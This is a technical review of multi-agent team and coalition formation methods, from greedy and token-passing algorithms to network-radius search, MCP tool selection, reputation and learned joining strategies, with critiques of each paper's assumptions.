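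But A is now evaluating two teams that it doesn't belong to. Rahwan and Jennings assume that agents report their results truthfully, and they leave the design of incentives for selfish agents to later work. *Distributing Coalition Value Calculations to Coalition Members* criticizes the first approach for duplicating work and the second for relying on agents to be truthful. Its algorithm, like Payne and Riley's, gives each agent only teams it could join.

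Adding up capabilities, as in step 3, can also mislead. Service and Adams (2011), in *Coalition Formation for Task Allocation*, distinguish cases in which members can pass resources to each other from cases in which they can't. A robot with a camera and a robot with a laser aren't equivalent to one robot with both. Software agents can share more than robots can, but not everything. If C is allowed to read confidential records and B can write code, the pair has both capabilities, but C might not be allowed to show B the records.

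### Agents in several teams, and tasks in order

In the two-task example, E is the cheapest checker for both tasks. If E may join two teams, A and E do task 1 for 3, B and E do task 2 for 6, and the total falls from 11 to 9. The task that needs E's permission also gets done. Shehory and Kraus (1996), in *Formation of overlapping coalitions for precedence-ordered task-execution among autonomous agents*, argue more generally that limiting each agent to one team may waste resources and capabilities. Their version for overlapping teams is still greedy, but an agent that joins one team can join others as long as it has something left to contribute.

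Papers define "something left" differently. In *Cooperative games with overlapping coalitions* (2010), an agent can divide its resources among teams working on different tasks, so it might give six of its ten hours to one team and four to another. In *Achieving Multi-Tasking Robots in Multi-Robot Tasks* (2020), a robot can serve two teams at once if the physical constraints of their tasks are compatible, for instance if one position satisfies both. A language-model agent has no position, but it may have a limit on tokens per minute, and its owner can often start a second copy. Limiting each agent to one team makes little sense where copying is cheap.

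The order of work also matters, because a program can't be checked before it is written. This makes E easier to share, since E can check task 1 while B is still coding for task 2. But it also gives the greedy rule a new way to fail. Suppose a cheap, valuable task can start only after an expensive one that is worth almost nothing. If the agents compare value with cost separately for each task, they will favor the valuable task but be unable to start it, because no team will form for the one that must come first. One solution is to evaluate a task together with everything that has to come before it.

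The quality of one agent's work can affect the next agent's, as when A's outdated figure ruined B's program in the earlier example. Precedence alone doesn't capture this. *Multi-Robot Coordination and Cooperation with Task Precedence Relationships* (2022) represents the tasks as a graph with rewards on both its nodes and its edges, so that doing one task well can raise the reward for a task that depends on it. In such a model, it can be worth paying more for a careful agent early on, which a search for the cheapest team would never do.

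### A cheap team is not always a valuable one

Shehory and Kraus's guarantee limits cost, but Service and Adams point out that it doesn't limit the loss of value. In the example above, the greedy team costs 7 and the cheapest team costs 6, whatever the task pays. If the task pays 10, their values are 3 and 4, so the greedy team delivers three quarters of the possible value. If the task pays 6.50, the greedy team loses 0.50 while the cheapest team earns 0.50.

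Guaranteeing a high total value is harder. Service and Adams prove that, with m tasks and no further restrictions, it is NP-hard even to get within a factor of nearly m of the best total value. Capping team size makes such a guarantee possible, and one of their algorithms modifies Shehory and Kraus's and takes no longer to run.

The cap on team size limits the damage one bad choice can do. Suppose each agent can join only one team, and the agents always form the most valuable remaining team first. A chosen team of three can block at most four teams of the ideal solution: one for each member it takes, and one that would have done the same task. None of those four is worth more than the chosen team, because the agents would have formed it first. So the result is worth at least a quarter of the ideal, or at least 1/(k + 1) of it with a cap of k. This guarantee applies to the value the user gets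 rather than the cost, although a quarter sounds much worse than a cost within 1.83 times the minimum.

*Forming Efficient Agent Groups for Completing Complex Tasks*, by Manisterski, David and colleagues, also gives an exact algorithm, for tasks made of subtasks where the owner fixes a payment for each whole task. The algorithm takes time exponential in the number of tasks, so it suits problems with few tasks and many agents. It needs a controller that has collected the agents' information.

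In *Extremely Large Collective Coalition Formation* (2026), Pusalkar and Adams still describe growth in the number of agents and tasks as the main obstacle for robot collectives, and they turn to a different family of methods, in which agents choose their own teams.

### When one team's work constrains another's

The methods so far judge teams one at a time, which doesn't work when a rule covers several tasks, such as a joint budget. *Decentralized Coalition Structure Formation for Interdependent Tasks Allocation* (Ahmadoun, Bonzon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four agents, two tasks, and a limit of three agents across both tasks. One pair of agents suits the first task and the other pair suits the second, but using both pairs would exceed the limit.

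Their method passes a token from agent to agent. The token is a message with the best set of teams found so far and the characteristics of the agents that have held it. At the start, each agent knows its own characteristics, all the tasks with their requirements, and which other agents are available. The agents then work in two stages:

- During the first round, the agent holding the token looks for an assignment that meets every requirement, using only the agents it has learned about. If there isn't one, it joins a task it can help with and passes the token on. The last agent to get the token knows about everybody, so if it finds nothing, no solution exists.
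- In later rounds, each holder tries to improve the solution by changing its own task, replacing another agent or swapping places with one. It keeps a change only if the overall score rises and all the requirements still hold. The process stops when no agent can find an improvement.

Like Shehory and Kraus's algorithm, this one is "anytime", meaning that the agents can stop at any point after the first solution and use the best one they have found.

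Ahmadoun and colleagues simulated drones inspecting ship hulls in a port, with up to 100 drones and 20 tasks, and ran 200 random scenarios for each of fourteen sizes. They compared their method with a central solver that had 20 minutes to find the best assignment. Their method reached 55% to 71% of the central solver's score in the first round and 71% to 93% after the later rounds. The results were weakest with 100 drones.

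| Drones, tasks | Score, token method | Score, central solver | Seconds, token method | Seconds, central solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 2.9 | 48.0 |
| 20, 10 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 43.9 | 1,184.4 |
| 50, 5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 76.4 | 0.3 |
| 100, 5 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 209.3 | 1.2 |
| 100, 20 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 1,073.8 | 1,158.6 |

The central solver was faster than Ahmadoun and colleagues' token method in ten of the fourteen problem sizes and scored higher in all fourteen. The token method was faster on the largest problem, which Ahmadoun and colleagues stress, and it did best on speed in some of the cases with many tasks. It was also quicker to establish that a problem had no solution, taking about 70 seconds for 20 drones and 10 tasks, compared with 400 for the central solver.

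I would also hesitate to call the method fully decentralised, although Ahmadoun and colleagues do. By the end of the first round, one agent holds every agent's data and solves the whole problem alone, and they describe each token holder's job in that round as a centralised problem. The method does avoid a permanent centre, but the agent with the token is briefly a single point of failure, because the published algorithm has no step for replacing a token lost when an agent crashes.

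### What the agents have to know

These methods differ less in how much information they need than in who has it and when.

| Method | What the agents need before they start |
|---|---|
| Exact or greedy search by A | A knows every agent's skills and costs |
| Greedy search by broadcast | A can reach every agent, and each agent knows its own skills and costs |
| Shehory and Kraus | Every agent knows all the tasks and can reach all the other agents to exchange capabilities and announcements |
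| Rahwan and Jennings's division of work | Every agent also knows its own number and how many agents there are |
| Ahmadoun and colleagues | Every agent knows all the tasks and the list of available agents, and the token supplies the rest |

All of them need some way to reach every agent that might join. That's reasonable for a fleet of drones with one owner, but on an open network no one has a full list of agents. The guarantees don't cover this problem because they compare a team only with the cheapest one among the agents that took part in the search. If A can reach only its direct neighbours, B and C, an exact search will return A, B and C at a cost of 9, which is the cheapest team those three can form.

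## Searching only nearby agents for a minimum-effort team

When nobody has a full list of agents, A can start with the agents it is directly connected to and look further away only if it has to. In *Internet of Agentic AI*, Yang and Zhu build a team-formation method around this idea, limiting the search by a hop radius, the maximum number of network links from the initiator. In the five-agent example, a radius of 1 includes B and C, and a radius of 2 adds D and E.

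### Teams on a network

Each node in the network is an organisation or computing platform that hosts one or more agents, and a link joins two nodes that can communicate directly. The distance between two nodes is the smallest number of links on a path between them. A team is now a set of nodes and must still include the one where the task arises.

A task is "k-degree feasible" if some covering team lies entirely within k links of the initiator. The task's feasibility radius is the smallest such k, or infinity if no team on the network covers the task. In the example the feasibility radius is 1, because A, B and C cover the task. If C left, the radius would be 2.

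The path between two team members may run through nodes outside the team. If A hires D, B or C has to pass messages between them, but only team members share the reward. That wouldn't matter in a network with one owner, but a separate company that owned B or C might want a fee for forwarding.

On the internet, an agent can contact any other agent whose address it has, so a link has to mean something else, such as already being acquainted. Laws and Nita-Rotaru measure nearness by trust. A PANDA agent joins by getting certificates from existing members, and each agent trusts only those it can reach through a chain of at most n certificates. In a simulation of 1,000 agents that each collected two certificates, chains of up to three certificates reached nearly 100 other agents when they started from the agent itself, and nearly 70% of the collective when they started from the network's founding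 agents.

### The workflow and its rewards

Yang and Zhu describe the work as a directed graph. Each node is a subtask that needs one skill, and an arrow from one subtask to another means that the second uses the first one's output. The graph has no loops, so E can check B's program, but the plan can't include sending it back to B for another attempt. The results of the subtasks at the end of the graph make up the final output.

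The clinic example from earlier is a chain of five subtasks, one for each institution: digitising the forms, reading the scans, making a diagnosis, checking coverage and drug interactions, and explaining the result to the patient.

A member's payoff from joining is

payoff_i = w_i − c_i(u_i) − m_i

where w_i is the member's share of the reward, u_i is its effort, c_i(u_i) is what that effort costs it, and m_i is its cost of communicating with every other member. The shares must add up to the whole reward.

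Suppose A's task pays 10, A hires D for 7, and communication costs each of them 0.50. D's payoff is 7 − 5 − 0.50 = 1.50. A keeps 3, so its payoff is 3 − 1 − 0.50 = 1.50.

A team and a workflow are feasible together if they meet six conditions:

1. The team covers the task.
2. For every subtask, some member has the right skill.
3. The workflow gives a well-defined result.
4. The reward for that result is finite and not negative.
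5. The reward is at least as large as the members' total costs.
6. Some division of the reward gives each member at least its own costs.

Condition 6 follows from condition 5, because if the reward exceeds the total costs, the team can pay each member its costs and give the remainder to anyone. Condition 2 also follows from condition 1, as long as the list of required skills includes every skill the workflow uses. In practice, a team only has to cover the required skills and earn a reward that exceeds its total costs.

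### How the search works

Among the feasible teams within a given radius, the minimum-effort problem asks for the one whose agents put in the least total effort. The algorithm, which runs from the node where the task arises, works as follows:

1. Set the radius to 1.
2. Find all the nodes within that radius.
3. List the sets of those nodes that include the initiator and cover the task.
4. For each set, try to assign the subtasks to its members, and check the feasibility conditions.
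5. If any set passes, return the one with the least effort and stop.
6. Otherwise increase the radius by 1 and go back to step 2, up to a maximum radius.

If we treat each agent's cost in the example as its effort and ignore communication, the only covering team at radius 1 is A, B and C, with a total effort of 9. The task pays 10, so the team is feasible and the search stops. It never reaches D, one link further away, who would have reduced the total to 6 and raised A's surplus from 1 to 4.

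If the task pays only 8, the team of A, B and C fails the payment test because it costs 9. The search then moves on to radius 2 and finds the team of A and D, which costs 6 and leaves a surplus of 2. A does better with the lower reward because it has to keep looking.

The algorithm correctly solves the problem for the smallest radius that works, but that radius has no particular connection to the team that needs the least effort. Choosing the smallest radius could still make sense if communicating over distance took a lot of effort, but not in this example. Suppose each member spends x effort on communication for every link between it and each teammate. A and D then spend 4x in total, while A, B and C spend at least 6x because they have three pairs of members to connect. D is the better choice at any value of x.

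### How effort becomes quality

In the numerical study, Yang and Zhu assume that the quality of the whole workflow is

O = product over all members of α_i · (1 − exp(−ρ_i · u_i))

Here α_i is the highest reliability that member i can reach, and ρ_i is how quickly its reliability improves with effort. More effort always increases reliability, but each additional unit adds less. Since the terms multiply, one unreliable stage lowers the reliability of the whole chain.

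The reward is β · log(1 + O), where β sets the scale. The penalty for effort is a fixed amount per unit, plus an amount that grows with the square of the effort to represent delays and the overhead of coordinating long runs.

The table shows a chain of five stages with every α and ρ set to 1. The last three columns use β = 12, a cost of 0.2u + 0.05u² per stage, and free communication. These costs are only illustrative.

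| Effort per stage | Quality of one stage | Quality of all five | Reward | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 1.25 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 4.73 | 3.00 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 6.88 | 5.25 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 7.78 | 8.00 | −0.22 |

At effort 2 each stage looks fairly reliable, but the whole chain scores below 0.5. Effort 3 raises the score to 0.77. The chain's score can't exceed the product of the α values at any effort, so five institutions that each reach at most 0.95 can't score above about 0.77 together.

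The table also shows why minimising effort is a strange goal. If the initiator can set the effort as well as pick the team, the least effort that passes the tests is zero, because the reward and cost are both zero. A small communication cost rules that out, but the initiator would then choose the lowest effort that breaks even. In the table's setting, an effort of 1.1 per stage already covers its cost, and the chain's quality is 0.13. The surplus is largest at an effort of about 2.5, where the quality is 0.65. Setting a minimum quality or maximising surplus instead would fix this. The problem doesn't arise in the simulation because each node's effort is fixed.

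The formula also doesn't account for one agent correcting another. Searching and coding at effort 3 give a quality of 0.90, and adding a checker at the same effort lowers it to 0.86 because the checker's term is below 1. A real checker would catch some of the coder's errors. The formula suits a chain in which every stage has to succeed and no agent can repair an earlier mistake. That may be roughly true of reading a handwritten form, but it describes testing a program poorly.

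### The simulated health-care network

For the simulation, Yang and Zhu generated a random network of 40 nodes and gave each a random subset of the five health-care skills, along with its own efficiency, costs and level of effort. The search could go as far as radius 4. It found a feasible team at radius 2, with three members:

| Node | Skills it brings |
|---|---|
| 0 (the initiator) | digitising forms, teleconsultation |
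| 20 | reading scans, diagnosis |
| 22 | checking coverage |

The team cost 4.51 and earned a reward of 8.25, for a surplus of 3.74. The surplus depends on the chosen scale, β. Since O can't exceed 1, the reward can't exceed about 0.69β (taking the natural logarithm). A reward of 8.25 therefore requires a β of at least 11.9. With β at 6, no team could have earned more than 4.16, so this one would have failed the payment test.

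As the search went through the candidates, the effort required by the best team so far dropped sharply and then levelled off. The paper interprets this as a sign that the search finds a nearly optimal team early. But that holds only within radius 2, because the search didn't look at nodes three or four links away, which might have formed a team requiring less effort.

They also repeated the simulation while varying the maximum number of skills an agent could have. When the maximum was higher, the search found a team at a smaller average radius, and the average team was smaller. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because if no agent has more than x of the five skills, a team needs at least 5/x agents. That means five agents when x is 1, but possibly only one when x is 5.

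The model may also overstate the value of breadth. Each node has one reliability and one efficiency for everything it does, so being a generalist doesn't make a node worse at reading scans than an imaging centre. Yet the paper's case for cooperation is that specialist institutions outperform general-purpose models.

The quality formula is also hard to apply to this team. The set-up matches five subtasks to five institutions one for one, and the formula has one term per institution, but the chosen team has three nodes doing the five subtasks. Read literally, the formula would have only three terms, and at effort 2 with every α and ρ at 1, quality would rise from 0.48 to 0.65 just because fewer institutions share the same work. Using one term per subtask would avoid this.

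The problem definition minimises effort, but the case study picks the team with the lowest cost, which can be a different team. For example, a node that needs two units of effort at a price of 3 per unit takes less effort than a node that needs four units at a price of 1, but it costs 6 instead of 4. Minimising cost is better for a user who is paying, and changing one line of the definition would make it match.

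The simulation used labels for skills and an assumed curve relating effort to quality, and it didn't run a language model. The results show that the search works as designed on a network like this one, but they can't show that a team of actual agents would do the work well, or that more tokens would improve it at the assumed rate.

### Looking further

The simplest fix to the stopping rule is for A to keep searching out to the maximum radius after it finds a feasible team, then choose the best team found. To limit the extra messages, A could tell more distant agents its current team's total effort and ask only for offers that would lower it. In the example, D would reply and the total would fall by 3.

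The benefit of a wider search depends on the network. *SPFR* (Qin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a related problem in which a task goes to a single agent. Each agent keeps a table of the services within a fixed number of links. The agent holding a task scores each suitable agent in its table on fit, workload and price, lowers the score by about 8% for each link of distance, and passes the task one link towards the highest scorer. The next agent repeats the comparison with its own table, so the search area moves with the task.

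They varied the radius on the layout of a real network with 74 nodes:

| Radius | Utility | Tasks completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.589 | 76.6% |
| 2 | 0.722 | 91.2% |
| 3 | 1.64% higher than at radius 2 | – |

Increasing the radius from 2 to 3 also doubled the size of the tables and multiplied the background traffic by 2.6. A radius of 2 was therefore a good compromise for picking one agent. A team needs several agents with different skills, so a wider search probably helps, though the simulation doesn't test this.

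Letting the search area move also helped. In a separate test, Qin and colleagues created tasks for which a better agent lay just outside the starting agent's view. Choosing again at every step raised utility by 18% compared with keeping the first choice. In the example, A might first pass its task towards B or C, and whichever of them is next to D would then see D. A team would need an extra rule to keep some agent responsible for the task while it moves.

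Across three networks, searching only nearby agents took about 81 times fewer messages per task than searching the whole network on request, and kept 98% of the full search's utility. But the local method also requires agents to tell their neighbours regularly what they can do, and these announcements added 292 messages per task. That brings its total to 296, compared with about 305 for the full search. The local method therefore saves many messages only if the agents would exchange these announcements anyway, or if there are enough tasks to spread them over.

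### Listing fewer teams

Listing every possible team is slow, but this is also easy to fix by searching only nearby nodes. If each node has four links, at most 4 other nodes are one link away from the initiator, and at most 16 are within two links. Within three links the limit would be 52, more than the 39 other nodes in the simulated network.

| Radius | Other nodes within reach, at most | Possible teams | Teams with at most three recruits |
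|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 | 697 |
| 3 | 39 | about 550 billion | 9,920 |

The initiator in the simulation had two of the five skills, so a team with no superfluous members needs at most three recruits, one for each missing skill. In this formula, extra members add cost without raising quality. The 9,920 checks in the last column are therefore enough to find the lowest-cost team, and a computer can do them easily.

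If each node's cost doesn't depend on its teammates, the previous section's method of recording the lowest cost for every combination of missing skills is faster still, taking about 39 × 8 = 312 steps here. It doesn't work directly when communication costs depend on which two nodes have to talk. It can also miss a feasible team, because the lowest-cost team might be too unreliable to cover its costs while a slightly more expensive one would make a profit.

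PANDA avoids the listing by using a greedy rule when the goal is a team of as few agents as possible. Each agent keeps an index of which agents offer each skill. For each skill, the initiator asks a few candidates how many teams they already belong to and takes the least busy. Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested this with up to a million agents. Forming a team took milliseconds, and beyond a certain number of agents the time stopped growing, because the initiator asks a fixed number of candidates. These times leave out network delay, which adds the time the slowest candidate takes to reply. The greedy rule also solves an easier problem, since the initiator looks for free agents without comparing what they cost or how much effort they would need.

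A different greedy rule keeps adding the agent that most increases the team's value, and stops when the increase no longer covers that agent's cost. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) tested this rule in a simulation with eight agents. The rule reached 99.5% of the best possible value with about two agents on average, while using all eight reached 38.8%. When the simulation broke the rule's assumptions, the rule reached as little as 66%.

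The main assumption is diminishing returns: an agent adds less value the more agents the team already has. Yang and Zhu's quality formula violates this badly because the output is worth nothing until every stage has an agent working on it, so the earlier recruits appear to add nothing. Suppose D leaves the network, and A's task pays 10 only when it is complete. Adding B, C or E alone to A gives no working result, so the rule stops immediately, although A, B and E together would earn a surplus of 3. A rule that counts missing skills doesn't have this problem.

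### What the initiator has to know

The search is local in that the initiator doesn't need to know about the whole network. But within the search radius, the initiator alone lists the teams, tests them, assigns the subtasks and settles the rewards. It is an orchestrator for the length of the task, although Yang and Zhu's design has no permanent one.

To calculate a team's quality and cost, the initiator also has to know each node's skills, its reliability, how fast it improves with effort, what its effort costs, and what it costs to communicate with the others. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that hospitals and insurers won't share proprietary information with a central controller. They might prefer sharing it with a clinic for one task, but the clinic would see the same kind of data.

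Asking each node to quote a price and a promised quality, instead of looking up its data, would let it keep most of that data private, but it could then exaggerate its price. In auction theory, "incentive-compatible" usually means that honest reporting is an agent's best strategy, but in this paper it means that a member does at least as well by staying as by leaving. The truthful payments described earlier could encourage honest reporting, but they sometimes exceed what a task earns, so they don't fit easily with shares that must add up to the reward.

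Even the weaker guarantee, that members prefer to stay, depends on assuming that the payoff from leaving is zero because there is only one task at a time. Staying is then worthwhile for any member who doesn't lose money, so the incentive condition becomes the same as the payment test. The paper leaves the case of several simultaneous tasks for future work.

The best team in the example could change if several tasks were competing for agents. Suppose another initiator offers D a profit of 3. A now has to pay D 8 to cover its cost of 5 and match the offer, which leaves A with a profit of 1. If the other offer is a profit of 5, D wants 10, which is everything A's task earns. A should then hire B and E, but a search that assumes D would earn nothing elsewhere still returns A and D. Using D's real alternative is difficult because A would have to know what other initiators are offering, and their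 offers depend on what A offers.

A member may also stay but do less than it promised. If D receives a fixed 7 for work that costs 5, its profit is 2. If it does half the work at half the cost, its profit is 4.5. The feasibility conditions don't rule this out because they only compare staying with leaving. Paying D according to the final result would reduce the temptation, but when a chain of five agents produces a bad result, the result alone doesn't show who was at fault. Yang and Zhu list working out responsibility as an open problem.

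### A layer above the Model Context Protocol

Yang and Zhu propose using the method with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that connects language-model applications to outside tools. The model that receives a task would act as the initiator, and the available tools would be the candidates for its team. Before the model calls any tool, an added layer would select a set that covers the workflow and is worth the effort. The model would then call those tools in the normal way, so MCP itself wouldn't change. Yang and Zhu describe this layer but don't build it.

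There is much less to search in this setting. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application that runs the model, called the host, creates a separate client to communicate with each tool server. Servers can't access each other, and the host controls anything that passes between them. Every server is therefore one link from the host, so widening the search radius would never reach a new one. A server might have its own agent behind it, with further tools, but these would be hidden from the host.

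This simplifies the calculation, because tools that never communicate with each other have no communication effort that depends on the pair. If the layer only has to find the lowest-effort set of tools with the right skills, the step-by-step method from the previous section will find it exactly. But the host already controls the tools permanently, so the layer would be improving an orchestrator's choice of tools.

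The layer also needs every tool to advertise its price, its delay and how its quality changes with effort. Tools in MCP have descriptions, but the protocol doesn't require servers to provide this information. Since the July 2026 release, a client can ask for a server's "capabilities" before doing anything else, but these are technical features, such as whether the server offers tools or can send notifications. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) write in *The New MCP Roadmap* that a working group is still developing "server cards", which would let a client learn about a server without connecting to it.

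They also note that authorisation in MCP assumes a person will approve access in a browser. An agent that recruits tools from other organisations unattended needs its own identity, and a standard way to handle this is on the roadmap. Until then, the layer is easiest to use with tools that a user has already approved.

A host could estimate prices and delays from its records of past calls. Reliability is harder to estimate, because those records show that a tool answered but not whether the answer was right. The host would have to check results and track which tools did well on which kinds of task.

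## Learning whom to work with from local experience

An agent that has worked with others before can judge them by its own records as well as by what they advertise. Suppose D has worked for A eight times and succeeded four times. A's estimate of D's success rate depends on what A assumed before the first job. If A treated every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior), its estimate after s successes in n jobs is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For D this gives 5/10, or 0.5.

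D costs 5 per attempt, so A should expect each success to cost about 10. Adding A's own cost of 1, the team of A and D now costs 11. The team of A, B and E costs 7 if B and E always succeed, and it stays below 11 as long as both succeed more than 60% of the time. (The figure of 10 comes from dividing by D's average success rate, which is a shortcut. Averaging the cost over all the rates that fit D's record gives 11.25, which doesn't change the choice.) The calculation assumes that A notices a failure and can try again.

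If B and E are fully reliable, D has to succeed more than five times in six to be the cheaper choice. Starting from 4 out of 8, D would need 21 successes in a row to get there. But A has stopped hiring D, so D's record can't improve, even if its owner has since replaced it with a much better model.

### The newcomer problem

Now suppose a new agent, F, offers coding and checking together for 5. F has no record, so the formula gives it a success rate of 1/2, the same as D. A won't hire F either, although F might succeed every time.

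A could settle this by trying F once and falling back on B and E if F fails. Suppose half of all newcomers always succeed and half always fail. The task then costs 5 if F succeeds and 11 if it fails, an average of 8, compared with 6 for using B and E from the start. In half the cases, A gains a partner that saves 1 on every later task, so the trial breaks even on average after four more tasks. An initiator with only one task should skip the trial, and if every initiator has only one task, nobody ever tries F.

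F can get chosen by cutting its price. If it charges less than 3, its expected cost per success is under 6, and five straight successes would then justify the full price of 5. Initiators could also pool their records in a reputation system, so that one trial informs all of them. But they would then have to trust each other's reports, and B's owner has a reason to invent failures by F.

Being generous to newcomers creates another problem, because an agent can easily register under a new name. An agent that succeeded in one of its eight jobs has an estimated success rate of 0.2, and it can raise this to 0.5 by registering again. Even D, whose estimate wouldn't change, would need only 5 successes in a row under a new name instead of 21.

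Language models have chosen badly between known and unknown partners. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model hand arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The model didn't know these rates, but before each choice it saw how often it had used each peer and how well that peer had done. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one peer within a few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs that was the worse peer.

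The mistake lost only about 5 correct answers in 50 in this test, whose newest model dates from 2025. Still, the standard remedy, the Upper Confidence Bound rule (UCB), is simple and did better. It adds a bonus to each peer's observed success rate, shrinks the bonus as the peer gets more jobs, and picks the peer with the highest total. Choi and colleagues built a version that also considers how much a peer's answers differ from the agent's own, and it improved results on real tasks. Prompting the models to balance trying new peers against using good ones often did worse than picking peers at random.

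A bonus helps a newcomer only if the newcomer is among the agents being compared. In *Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a router first shortlists agents for each task by skill match, past success and recent reliability, then applies the bonus only to agents on the shortlist. This saves a lot of messages, but an agent with a weak record or none may never be shortlisted. The router also learns partly from whether an agent's answer agreed with the majority, so it can come to prefer agents that make the same error. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and limit the weight of agreement.

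### Learning when to join

*Local Strategy Learning in Networked Multi-Agent Team Formation*, by Bulka, Gaston and desJardins, describes a model in which each agent decides for itself which team to start or join, with no initiator like A choosing its partners. The agents are connected in a fixed network, and each has one skill. Every agent knows about every task, but can see only its direct neighbours' skills and current state.

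A team has to be connected, meaning every member must be a neighbour of another member. An agent can therefore commit to a task if nobody has committed yet, or if one of its neighbours has. After committing, it can't withdraw. If the team is still incomplete when the task's announcement expires, its members become free again and have wasted the time they spent waiting.

In the five-agent example, this rule prevents A and D from forming a team by themselves because they are two links apart. If B is the agent between them, A, B and D could form a team, but it would cost 10 and B would add nothing.

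Bulka and colleagues have each agent learn from its own history how likely a team is to fill up if the agent commits. Each time it commits, the agent records its neighbours' skills and states, the slots still open, and how long the task has been on offer. It later adds whether the team formed. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that is easy to update, turns these records into a probability. Each agent uses separate classifiers for starting a team and joining one because the two situations differ. Since the neighbours are learning too, old records lose weight at every step and count for half after about 1,400 steps.

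The agent also learns when to wait. Suppose it sees two tasks with estimated chances of success of 0.6 and 0.2. It would pick them in proportion to those chances, 75% and 25% of the time, which gives an average chance of 0.5. For each range of this average, the agent keeps one running score for committing and another for waiting, and updates them based on what happens. When a team succeeds, the agent also gives some credit to the waiting that came before it. The agent then chooses randomly between committing and waiting, with probabilities proportional to the two scores.

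This approach nearly breaks down when tasks are plentiful and most teams fail. Agents that see mostly failures stop committing and gather no more experience, so they never find out that conditions have improved. This is the counterpart of D's problem. Bulka and colleagues add two fixes. An agent idle for 100 steps must join something, and the classifiers discard many of the failures. Discarding failures makes the estimated chances of success too high, but the scores for committing and waiting partly correct for that because they come from real outcomes.

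The simulations used 30 networks of each of four types, each with 100 agents and about 400 links, and ran for 20,000 steps. A new task needing ten agents arrived at every step and took ten steps to do. Finishing every task would have required all the agents to be busy all the time, so even a very good method would miss many tasks.

The learned rules beat a random rule on all four types of network, and most of the improvement came in the first 3,000 steps. The random rule gives every open task, and the option of waiting, the same probability. It had already beaten the fixed rules that Bulka and colleagues tried, such as always joining when possible or preferring teams that are almost full. The learning agents didn't commit noticeably more often than the random ones, so the gain came from better choices about when and where to commit.

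Both methods still completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks. A greedy method with full information and no network restrictions reached 55%, so limited knowledge and connections together lowered the completion rate by more than learning raised it. Success here means only that a team formed, so the agents learn who tends to join but not who does good work.

### Changing the network

If the network limits which teams can form, agents might do better by changing it. In earlier work, Gaston and desJardins found that short paths and a few well-connected hubs allow more kinds of teams, and so more completed tasks. In 2005 they proposed strategies for agent-organised networks, in which agents replace their own links while tasks keep arriving.

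In the example, A could replace its link to C with one to D. A and D would then be a valid team, and the cost of A's task would fall from 9, for A, B and C, to 6. A would have the same number of links, so it wouldn't have to keep track of more agents. But if A was C's only neighbour, C could no longer join any team of more than one. The network would lose a checker, and A's records give it no reason to avoid that.

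### When costs are private

A record helps A judge a partner's reliability, but A may not know what the partner's work costs. In 2003 Sarit Kraus, Onn Shehory and Gilad Taase studied this problem in requests for proposals, where a customer publishes a job made up of subtasks and several service providers have to join together to do it before time runs out. All the providers may know what the job pays, but each knows only its own costs. Kraus, Shehory and Taase gave the agents a negotiation protocol and simple rules of thumb for choosing partners, and the agents' total payoff came very close to the best value found by experiment.

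The example shows why this is difficult. Suppose D is reliable again and A's task pays 10. A can always hire B and E for 6, leaving a profit of 3. A believes that D's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 9, and it has time for one offer. Its expected profit is highest if it offers 4.50. D's cost is 5, so D refuses and A hires B and E, although an offer of 5.50 would have made both A and D better off by 0.50.

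In a 2004 follow-up, the same three researchers report advantages for agents that compromise by accepting less than their estimated share so that a coalition forms. However, Bulka and colleagues point out that the earlier rules have an agent evaluate all possible coalitions. This requires the agent to see every task and every other agent, so the approach is not local.

### Learning one's own preferences

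Sometimes an agent doesn't know how much it gains from working with another until it has tried. Cohen and Agmon, in *Decentralized Online Learning by Selfish Agents in Coalition Formation* (2025), study this case with agents that don't communicate or coordinate. In each round, n agents choose among n rooms, and those in the same room form a coalition. Each agent has a mixed strategy, which gives its probability of entering each room. After each round it learns who else was in its room and its total gain from the group, but not how much each teammate contributed.

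Every pair of agents has an average value for each other, between −1 and 1, and an agent's expected gain is the sum of these values over its teammates. The goal is a set of strategies close to Nash-stable, meaning that no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own strategy. Cohen and Agmon measure progress by Nash regret:

R_T = sum over rounds t of max over agents i of (best_i(t) − V_i(t))

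V_i(t) is what agent i expects to gain in round t, and best_i(t) is the most it could expect from any other strategy if nobody else changed theirs. Each round adds the largest gap between the two to the total. If D could gain 0.4 by switching, E could gain 0.1 and the others nothing, the round adds 0.4. When the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average gap per round shrinks towards zero.

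The algorithm has each agent repeat these steps:

1. Pick a room at random according to the current strategy, and observe the teammates and the total gain.
2. Use linear regression to estimate how good each room would be, given who tends to go there.
3. Average this with earlier estimates, because a single round is very noisy.
4. Move the strategy a small step towards the room that now looks best.
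5. Mix in a little deliberate exploration, chosen to keep the estimates accurate for all rooms.

With high probability, the Nash regret after T rounds is at most on the order of n⁴ · √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The √T growth is the best possible up to such factors. Getting within ε of stability then takes on the order of n⁸/ε² rounds. For five agents and ε = 0.1, that is about 39 million rounds, but this is a worst-case bound and the algorithm might need far fewer. Cohen and Agmon leave experiments to future work.

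The bound assumes that all agents follow the algorithm and know the number of rounds in advance, and that any two agents value each other equally. It also assumes that values add up pair by pair. This excludes the report's example task, which has a lot of value when search, coding and checking are all present but none when only two are. The update in step 2 also seems to require information about who was in rooms the agent didn't enter, which the agent isn't supposed to observe.

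Low Nash regret doesn't guarantee good teams either. If every agent picks a room completely at random, all rooms look equally good and nobody gains by switching, so the regret is zero. Cohen and Agmon point this out and say they want strategies that reflect the agents' preferences, but the bound alone doesn't exclude random teams.

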